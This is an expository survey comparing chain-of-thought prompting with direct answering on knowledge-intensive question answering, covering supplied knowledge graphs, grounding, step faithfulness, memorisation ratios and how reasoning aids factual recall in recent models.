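# Chain-of-thought prompting versus direct answering in knowledge-intensive question answering, and when the steps ignore the supplied evidence

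## The two ways of prompting and the two sources of an answer

Knowledge-intensive question answering means answering questions that depend on particular facts about the world, such as which currency a country uses or who founded a company. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that puts eleven datasets on a single snapshot of Wikipedia, describes knowledge-intensive tasks as those that require a large body of information even when a person does them. Reasoning alone can't produce a fact such as a stranger's birthplace, so answering these questions requires a source of information.

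A large language model's answer can come from two sources. The first is the model's weights, which store many facts from the text it was trained on. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge, or memory. The second is the prompt, where a person or a program can write the relevant facts next to the question. A closed-book test gives the model the question and no facts.

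There are also two ways to prompt a model. Direct answering asks only for the answer. Step-by-step prompting, which most papers call chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning first. The choice of prompt is in principle independent of where the facts come from, but the two are hard to separate in practice because a model can write several sentences about the supplied facts and then give the answer it would have given without them.

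### How a graph becomes text

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (Microsoft, located within, Washington State). Triples that share an entity are linked, so a large set forms a network that a program can follow from one entity to another. Freebase, the public graph used for the tests in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024), holds around 126 million triples. Only a small selection of a graph that size fits in a prompt, and that selection is the supplied graph.

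*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) describes a simple way to add facts from a knowledge graph to a prompt. The program finds the entities mentioned in the question, looks them up in the graph and collects the triples attached to them. It writes each triple as a string of subject, relation and object, as in (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). Some entities have more than a thousand triples, most of them irrelevant to the question, so the program scores each string for similarity in meaning to the question and keeps the top few. It places these above the question, under a sentence that introduces them as useful facts.

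In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) writes the same triples in seven formats, from plain sentences to web-data formats such as JSON-LD. Fifty triples take an average of 644 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) as prose and 2,383 in the wordiest format. Two formats replace the names of relations with codes, so that "country" becomes "P17".

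The triples that lead from the entity in the question to the answer make up the answer path, and each link along the path is a hop. Canedo takes the path from the formal database query that comes with each benchmark question, and calls the true but unneeded facts around it distractors. A two-hop question should require the model to combine two facts. To ensure that questions need all their hops, *ImplicitHop* (2026), a test with chains of up to six hops from the public graph Wikidata, drops any chain in which a direct link joins two non-adjacent entities, because a model could use that link to skip the hops between them.

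### One question, two prompts

Here is an invented two-hop question with an invented supplied graph of six triples.

```
Facts, each as (subject, relation, object):
(Orvane Instruments, headquarters, Port Ellery)
(Orvane Instruments, founder, Mirel Tasko)
(Orvane Instruments, chief executive, Jana Wirth)
(Mirel Tasko, employer, Halverin Polytechnic)
(Mirel Tasko, birthplace, Dunmarrow)
(Jana Wirth, birthplace, Castrel)

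What is the birthplace of the founder of Orvane Instruments?
```

The answer path runs from Orvane Instruments to Mirel Tasko to Dunmarrow. The other four triples are distractors, and the two about Jana Wirth are the most misleading because they form a path of the same shape that ends in the wrong town.

| | Direct answering | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the text above | Reply with the answer only. | Think step by step, then give the answer. |
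| Output | Dunmarrow | The founder of Orvane Instruments is Mirel Tasko. The birthplace of Mirel Tasko is Dunmarrow. Answer: Dunmarrow |

Both columns contain the same facts and question. A program then extracts the answer from the output, which is trivial on the left and takes some parsing on the right. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tailor this program to each model and dataset. They also record where the answer appears in the output to check that the direct prompt produces it early.

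Step-by-step prompting in this form dates from 2022. Researchers had already trained models to write intermediate steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which held intermediate computations and were used mainly for work on programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the training with worked examples in the prompt. Most of its arithmetic tests used eight examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and the model followed the pattern on a new question. The direct baseline used examples with the reasoning left out.

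A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their method calls the model twice. The first call adds "Let's think step by step" after the question and collects the model's reasoning. The second call feeds that reasoning back, followed by a phrase that prompts for just the answer. For the direct baseline, they skip the reasoning call and use a phrase such as "The answer is".

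Much of the evidence in both papers comes from arithmetic and symbol puzzles, where the question contains nearly everything needed to solve it. Factual questions depend more on knowledge that the question doesn't contain, so a chain of thought can be logically valid and still rest on a fact that the model has wrong.

### Answering with steps as a sum over chains

Let q be the question, G the supplied graph, c a chain of written steps and a an answer. A model that reasons first produces some chain and then produces an answer after that chain. Its overall probability of giving the answer a is therefore

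p(a | q, G) = Σ_c p(c | q, G) · p(a | q, G, c)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. Call p(c | q, G) the chain factor and p(a | q, G, c) the answer factor. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, both work with this sum, writing the whole input as a single variable. They treat the chain as a latent variable, meaning one to average over, since many different chains can end in the same answer.

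Invented numbers for the Orvane question show the arithmetic. Suppose the model writes a chain through the founder 80% of the time and then answers "Dunmarrow" with probability 0.95. It writes a chain through the chief executive 15% of the time and then answers "Dunmarrow" with probability 0.02. In the remaining 5%, it writes an unfocused chain about the headquarters and then answers "Dunmarrow" with probability 0.30. The total probability of "Dunmarrow" is 0.760 + 0.003 + 0.015, or about 78%. In practice, nobody can add up all possible chains, but sampling gives an estimate. Phan and colleagues point out that the popular method of running the prompt many times and taking the most common answer amounts to a random-sampling estimate of the most likely answer under this sum.

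In direct answering, the model assigns the answer a single probability, without summing over chains. Zhou and colleagues state that this probability differs from the sum, even for the same model. Steps help on a given question when the sum puts more weight on the right answer than the direct probability does. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives the standard reason to expect this, which is that a chain can break one difficult inference into several easier ones. Finding the founder takes one look-up, and finding a known person's birthplace takes another. But if the model follows the chief executive's chain more often than it would have answered Castrel directly, the steps reduce accuracy.

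The formula has no separate symbol for memory, which is part of p because it is stored in the weights that turn a prompt into probabilities. Both factors can therefore draw on the graph or on memory. A question from *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this: which currency does the country whose capital is Paris use? Suppose an experimenter edits the supplied graph so that France's currency is the French franc. If the model writes "France uses the French franc", the chain comes from the graph, but if it writes "France uses the euro", the chain comes from memory. The answer can then come from a different source than the chain. A model that has written "France uses the French franc" may still answer "euro", because nothing in the formula requires the answer to follow from the chain.

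Phan and colleagues assume that obligation holds in their main model. The chain fully determines the answer, so the answer factor is always 0 or 1, and memory can affect the answer only through the written steps. At the opposite extreme, the answer factor has the same value after every chain, so the steps don't affect the answer and the sum equals that value. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes, and where a given model falls has to be determined empirically.

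### The four-cell comparison

Two prompts and two sources give four conditions, and the best-controlled experiments test all four on the same questions. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | No graph | Graph | Gain from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Step-by-step | 46% | 71% | +25 points |
| Gain from steps | +6 points | +1 point | Interaction: −5 |

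Step-by-step prompting adds 6 points without the graph and 1 point with it, so the interaction is 1 − 6 = −5 points. The graph's gains give the same figure, since it adds 25 points with step-by-step prompting and 30 with direct answering. Researchers who tested only without the graph would therefore recommend step-by-step prompting for factual questions, while those who tested only with it would conclude that the steps waste tokens.

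A negative interaction can mean that a few of the questions the model gets right only with steps in the closed-book test are ones it gets right with the graph anyway. It can also reflect a ceiling, because the supplied graph does not always contain the answer. In Canedo's material, only 92 of 117 answerable questions had every correct answer in the graph. If the graph behind the invented table covered 72% of the questions, a model already scoring 70% could gain almost nothing from steps except by recalling answers from memory.

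The comparison is also easily confounded if the wording of the prompt changes between cells. Canedo first told the model to use only the provided facts when there was a graph and dropped that instruction when there was none. The graph then seemed to hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions, but Canedo retracts that finding in the same paper because the two cells differed in instruction as well as in evidence. If both cells keep the instruction, however, a model that receives no facts mostly withholds what it could have recalled, so the no-graph cell is a poor measure of its memory.

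Even a perfectly matched set of four accuracies does not show where the answers came from. Pham and colleagues observe that a model may associate France with the euro from training while the graph supports the same answer through the path from Paris to France to euro. The output "euro" is correct either way. In the invented example, the accuracies would still be 70% and 71% if 60 of the 70 correct direct answers came from the graph and 10 from memory, while 35 of the 71 correct step-by-step answers came from the graph and 36 from memory. The closed-book column sets only a loose limit. If adding a graph does not improve recall, memory can account for at most 40 of the 70 correct direct answers and 46 of the 71 with steps.

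### Altered graphs and the memorisation ratio

Experimenters can test whether an answer came from the supplied graph or from the model's memory by making the two disagree. They do this with an altered graph, which is a supplied graph changed on purpose so that it supports a different answer or none. Pham and colleagues make both kinds of change for the Paris question. One version replaces the euro with the French franc, so a model that follows the graph should answer "French franc". Another removes a link in the answer path, so the model should say that the information is insufficient, and a confident "euro" suggests that it answered from memory. When *ImplicitHop* supplies facts in the prompt, it rules out memory by giving every entity an invented name.

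The usual summary number for such tests is the memorisation ratio, from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They worked with text passages and swapped the entity that answers the question, for example turning the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany into Taiwan. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer and how often it gave the substitute. With p_o for the first count and p_s for the second, the ratio is

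M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model answers 100 questions with an altered graph, and 60 answers follow the graph, 30 follow memory and 10 do neither, the ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%. A model that followed the graph 6 times, followed memory 3 times and gave unrelated answers to the other 91 questions would also score 33%. Because the ratio excludes answers that follow neither source, it can mislead unless their count is printed beside it.

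A low ratio may mean that the model attended to the evidence, or that it never had the original answer in memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) says the ratio cannot distinguish the two cases. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only questions that the model answered correctly before the swap. But the model was given the unaltered passage for those questions, so a correct answer did not prove that it could answer without it. A closed-book check is stricter. When *ImplicitHop* tests facts held in the weights, it asks the model about each one-hop fact separately and discards the chain if the model gets any of them wrong.

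When a graph has been altered, "correct" can also mean two things. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which uses the same benchmark as Pham and colleagues, has separate scores for matching the answer in the context, whether or not it is true, and for matching the real-world answer. "French franc" is correct only by the first score.

Whichever answer counts as correct, a program has to compare it with the output. Exact match gives a point only if the two strings are identical, typically after minor clean-up such as removing capitals and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that occur in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the output). If the correct answer is "Dunmarrow" and the model writes "town of Dunmarrow", exact match is 0, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Long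 outputs lose the most points. If extraction fails and the scorer receives an entire 15-word chain that contains "Dunmarrow" once, F1 drops to 0.125 even though the answer is right. A poor extraction program can therefore make step-by-step prompting look worse than it is.

### Grounding, path validity and step faithfulness

Written steps may help with these problems by showing how the model got to its answer, but how much they reveal depends on three separate properties.

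Grounding is the degree to which the answer depends on the supplied evidence rather than on memory. It can be tested by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Path validity is whether the written steps form a connected, factually correct path in the graph to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues check that the steps contain no factual errors, that each step starts from the conclusion of the previous one, and that the final answer is correct. Step faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. It is the hardest of the three to establish, and Wei and colleagues cautioned from the beginning that fully characterising the computations behind a model's answer remained an open question.

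The literature uses "faithful" for several of these properties. Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful when its path is valid. Canedo's "evidence faithfulness" is the share of cited triples that occur in the supplied graph. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also causally influenced it. A high score in one paper may therefore be no evidence of the property that another paper measures under the same name.

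Grounding can fail even when the path is valid and the steps are faithful. Suppose a model is given the Paris question with the unaltered graph, but recalls from training that Paris is the capital of France and that France uses the euro, writes both facts down and concludes "euro" from them. The path is valid because it matches the graph triple for triple, and the steps are faithful because the recalled facts did produce the answer. But the model would have written the same thing if the graph had contained "French franc". Wallat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation, and the resulting text looks identical to an answer that was actually based on the cited document.

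The Orvane Instruments example can also illustrate a failure of path validity alone. Suppose the model reads the graph, follows the chief executive instead of the founder, and writes that Jana Wirth's birthplace is Castrel. The answer is grounded, because changing her birthplace in the graph changes the answer. The steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but they lead to the wrong town.

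Step faithfulness can fail on its own when a shortcut happens to work. Suppose the model uses the first birthplace line in the list, which is the one for Dunmarrow, while its written steps follow a path through the founder. The answer depends on the graph and the path is valid, but swapping the two birthplace lines changes the answer to "Castrel", which nobody would predict from the written steps. Checking the chain against the graph would not reveal this. Detecting it requires an experiment that changes the input or the steps, or some way of looking inside the model.

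### Reasoning models and the direct prompt

All of this assumes that a direct prompt gets a direct answer, which was a safe assumption for the models of 2022. Reasoning models, however, are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning by default. In the format that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model writes its thinking between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Telling the model to reply with only the answer may shorten the answer without shortening the thinking. If so, both rows of the four-cell table measure a sum over chains, and the gap between them shows what a second, visible round of reasoning adds to the first.

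The problem also affects models not sold under that label. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ordinary chat systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Recording where the answer appears in the output catches this as long as the reasoning is visible. For models with a separate thinking stage, it is more reliable to turn that stage off, as *ImplicitHop* does when asking fifteen models about random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes. Even then, the direct-answering results are open to some doubt, because a model whose training rewarded long chains of reasoning may do worse without one than a model that never had such training. The benefit of steps would then look larger than it is.

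## Step-by-step and direct answers across tasks and from memory alone

By 2024, step-by-step prompting was the standard way to ask a model questions that seemed to need thought, although most of the evidence for it still came from mathematics. To see how far the gains extended, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three of that year's conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons across 264 datasets. When a paper tried several versions of either prompt, Sprague and colleagues used the best-scoring one.

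Answering step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across the other eleven categories of task, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Every kind of factual question was in this second group, including encyclopedic knowledge, multi-hop questions, and questions about a supplied text, table or knowledge graph. This comparison is a poor test of answering from memory, however, because the encyclopedic questions usually came with evidence.

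Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. Their knowledge group consisted of multiple-choice exams: two sets of school science questions; MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects; and a harder version, MMLU Pro. Average accuracy was 73.3% with direct answers and 77.5% with step-by-step answers. Most of that gain came from MMLU Pro, where scores rose by about 10 points, while scores on the easier science set rose by less than one point.

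Questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompting on MMLU. On the other questions, step-by-step and direct prompting scored nearly the same. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, but it can identify calculation that the subject heading would not suggest, such as in business questions about wealth. However, a model that writes out steps has more chances to write an equals sign, so this way of dividing the questions depends partly on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

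Their experiments on mathematics and logic problems support the same reading. They had models write a formal plan for each problem, then either answer immediately, work through the plan in steps, or pass it to an external program to execute. Having a plan brought only a small part of the benefit. Working through it brought much more, and the external program did best in most settings. Factual questions require little of this work, because once a model has recalled who founded a company and where that person was born, it has nothing left to compute.

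The multi-hop dataset in these tests was MuSiQue, whose short-answer questions each require combining several facts. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 62.4% with steps and 63.5% without. Steps helped six models and hurt eight, but most of the average loss comes from Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. The models were very probably given the passages of text that come with MuSiQue, since Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.7% of its questions correctly without steps but only 30% of one-hop questions from memory in *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026).

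StrategyQA comes closer to a multi-hop test of memory. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that depend on facts the question leaves out. Average accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.0% with steps, and 11 of the 14 models improved. Sprague and colleagues did not find this surprising, because StrategyQA was designed to reward methods that break a question into parts. Even so, the gain is a first sign that steps help more with factual questions when the facts have to come from memory.

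None of these comparisons gave the two prompts equal computation. A paragraph of reasoning takes far more computation to generate than a one-word answer, and Sprague and colleagues say that a fair test would let direct answering use the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. By that standard, a 0.7-point advantage doesn't show that step-by-step prompting is better.

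Yang and colleagues later ran a close version of that test on closed-book questions. They sampled 32 direct answers to each question and returned the most common one, which scored only marginally better than a single answer. Step-by-step prompting did better than voting, although its gains varied between models and datasets. The two methods didn't use exactly the same amount of computation, but the result makes it unlikely that steps help with recall only by giving the model more attempts.

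### Single facts with reasoning on and off

Sprague and colleagues excluded models specially trained in chains of thought from their literature survey. Some of these models can have their thinking stage switched on or off, which allows a cleaner test because the weights, and so the stored facts, are identical in both modes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this switch on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B in *Thinking to Recall*.

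They asked 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book datasets. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions on many topics, and EntityQuestions fills in fixed templates about a single relation. They scored the models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 3 of 100 samples right has a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@10 of about 27%.

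Reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve for all three models on both datasets, and the gap over direct answering often widened as k grew. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, as it did for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, it would raise pass@1 and leave pass@100 almost unchanged, so it must also have produced correct answers that 100 direct attempts hardly ever did.

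Pass@k does not penalize wrong answers, so a model could raise its score by guessing more widely. This is less of a concern for EntityQuestions, because Gekhman and colleagues picked four relations with many possible answers.

Breaking the question into parts doesn't explain the gains either. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as single-hop. Gekhman and colleagues compared the simple questions with those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, and found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones. The complex group was small and its confidence intervals were wide, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. But the benefit wasn't much weaker on the simple questions, as it should have been if it depended on decomposition.

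### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. Each generated token involves another pass through the network, so even meaningless text might improve the answer. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer.

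| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer per question | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler as long as the original reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A model may work better in reasoning mode whatever the filler's length, perhaps because it saw more training examples in that mode. To control for this, the researchers left reasoning mode on and used the filler sentence only once. The long filler consistently beat the short one, so length itself made a difference. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose with filler only up to 2,048 tokens and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

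One question in the paper isolates the effect. It asks what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 with long filler, but not with short filler.

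The second explanation is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier for the model to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones. They used a language model to extract the facts from each reasoning trace. They removed anything that restated the question or gave either the correct answer or the model's own final answer as the answer to the question. They then gave the remaining list back to the model, once with reasoning off and once in place of its reasoning. Each version had a control with meaningless text of similar length.

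The facts worked better than the meaningless text in both versions. With reasoning off, the short list recovered most of full reasoning's gain in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, the list in reasoning mode matched full reasoning with much less compute.

For example, the model answered "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" incorrectly with reasoning off, but correctly after a reasoning trace that listed the kings in order. The researchers then deleted the statement about the tenth king from the trace and supplied the remaining facts with reasoning off, and the model still answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

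The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the answer's name could still appear in an unrelated fact. Some lists may therefore have helped by showing the model the right name, which is a simpler effect than priming.

How much each mechanism contributes also depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain in pass@k to the recalled facts, but in the table above, filler alone gives more than three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on both datasets. This comparison is only approximate because the figures for ordinary reasoning come from a different analysis in the paper. Extra computation may often be enough for an answer the model could almost reach already, while related facts may matter more for answers it rarely produces.

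Recalled facts can also be wrong. The researchers used a search-enabled model to check the facts in every trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one factual error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false facts in the trace and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They plotted the success rate of traces with errors against that of error-free traces, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is still correlational, since the researchers did not insert false facts to test their effect. In a simulation that kept only traces with correct facts, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified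 rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. Using that method in practice would require a way to check the facts, and a search engine that could check them could also be used to look up the answer.

### Stored facts that a direct question does not reach

If reasoning works by improving recall, it should help with facts that a model has stored and do little for facts it hasn't. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't access. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and the researchers collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. Two of the researchers also worked on *Thinking to Recall*, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

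To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact. With thinking off, the model had to complete the sentence or answer a question in its place. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. To count a fact as known, they required the model to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, without the surrounding text. Two of the questions ran in the same direction as the article and two ran in reverse. For example, if an article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

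The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of these without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. In the models trained for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know directly. Thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model had not stored.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for the most-visited fifth. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise the right name but had difficulty producing it.

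Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models trained to think, thinking made repeated answers to the same question more consistently correct. This is the opposite of what they would have seen if thinking helped by making the answers more varied, so that one of several samples was more likely to be right. It also partly answers the worry about pass@k, since wider guessing would have made the answers less consistent.

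The size of the gap between stored and known facts depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if it passes either of two tests, whose text gives the model a strong hint, but it counts as known only if it passes all four tests. A model with somewhat unreliable recall would therefore appear to have many facts that count as stored but not known, even if nothing in particular blocked recall.

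In the best models, the recovery rate for facts that were not stored is also based on few cases, about 43 to 108 if 2–5% of the 2,150 facts are missing. Still, the difference between the two recovery rates is large and appears in all the models trained to think. This difference would be hard to explain if steps mainly helped models guess or deduce facts they lacked.

### Training a model to recall directly

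A model can also reach such facts without reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They told it to give a short answer with no reasoning and rewarded it whenever a second model judged the answer correct. Before testing, they removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the model could not simply have learned the answers during training.

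The table shows accuracy before and after training, in per cent. All answers are direct and closed-book.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

On the first three datasets, training raised accuracy by about 10 points on average. Prompting the untrained models for steps helped only sometimes, and much less than training did. On SimpleQA, the untrained models almost never answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reward and training did not help.

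The comparison is uneven because the training used up to 10,000 questions of the same kind as the test, while the step-by-step prompt used none. Some of the improvement may come from learning what sort of answer a dataset expects. But that can't be the whole explanation, because training on one dataset also improved results on the others, again except for SimpleQA. The comparison does show that a model with this training can recall many of these facts without written steps. Answering in a few words also takes much less computation than writing a paragraph of reasoning for every question.

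Yang and colleagues found that, after training, one or two samples were about as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 samples had been before. With 256 samples, most of the gap between the trained and original models disappeared. The training had largely raised the probability of correct answers that the original model already produced, but rarely. The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which 128 samples from the original model contained no correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, saw the gap between reasoning and direct answers persist or widen up to 100 samples. Reasoning may therefore recover some facts that this kind of training doesn't, but the two groups used different models and questions, and nobody has compared the methods on equal terms.

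### Thinking at all and thinking longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) seems to contradict these results. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers, here by making it reason for longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on three closed-book datasets. Two contain short factual questions, and the third, FRAMES, has questions that often need several hops. Depending on the model, they raised its effort setting, increased its thinking-token budget, or added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

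Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens but scored almost the same on all three datasets. GPT-5 gained 3–5 points on FRAMES when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, but didn't improve further at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models were the clearest exception. Zhao and colleagues attribute their gains to the fact that the smallest budgets often cut the reasoning off before it was complete.

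Wrong answers often became more common at higher effort. Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination ratio as the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, with refusals counted separately. On SimpleQA, the ratio rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Most models had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where an error on SimpleQA disappeared, it had declined to answer instead of finding the right answer.

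In some reasoning traces, the model becomes more confident in a guess as it generates support for it. In one, gpt-oss-20b first suggests that someone may have received an award in 2005, then invents supporting details and ends up fairly confident in that year, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that incorrect answers appear earlier in longer traces, 17% of the way through at high effort compared with 46% at low effort. But these percentages are relative to very different trace lengths. If the high-effort traces have eight times as many tokens, the incorrect answer appears after more tokens in them than in the low-effort traces. The repeated return to the same wrong answer is better evidence for their account than its early appearance.

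Nearly all of this compares some reasoning with more reasoning, while Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning with none, in an appendix, using six models that can answer without thinking. The table shows their SimpleQA results with thinking off and at a low setting. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

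| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

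The accuracy results are mostly consistent, because reasoning can help with recall and still stop helping after a short while. Turning thinking on helped four of the six models on SimpleQA and all six on FRAMES, where GPT-5 went from 14.6% to 64.9%. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough for these gains. The filler experiment fits this pattern, since the benefit of filler grew up to a certain length and then declined.

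The last column of the table shows that the two models improved in different ways. With thinking on, GPT-5 attempted more questions and got a much higher share of them right, as we would expect if its recall had improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about the same share right with thinking on or off, so its extra correct answers came mainly from attempting more questions. A study that reported only accuracy would count both models as successes. Gekhman and colleagues show that thinking makes more correct answers available, but their measure, pass@k, doesn't record how many more wrong answers a user would see, so the disagreement about hallucination remains.

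Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning must eventually stop helping. They consider facts that nobody could work out from general patterns, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose that the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and let I be the amount of information about it in the model's weights. Reasoning can rearrange that information but can't add to it, as long as the model has no outside source. A standard result called Fano's inequality then sets a minimum for the probability of error:

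P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

When a model has no information about a birthday with 365 possible dates, the lower bound on its error rate is about 88%, however long its reasoning is. The bound is loose, since pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The theorem doesn't rule out gains from thinking, because it limits performance by what the weights contain, not by what the model recalls when asked directly. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that more computation can help when a model holds the information and fails to use it, but not when the model lacks it. The WikiProfile results suggest that the strongest models are mostly in the first situation for Wikipedia facts. The two small Qwen models, which gained nothing on SimpleQA, may lack the information.

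The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 points. Part of the benefit with search probably came from the model running more searches, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning steps help when all the evidence is in the prompt.

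### Steps as a search of memory

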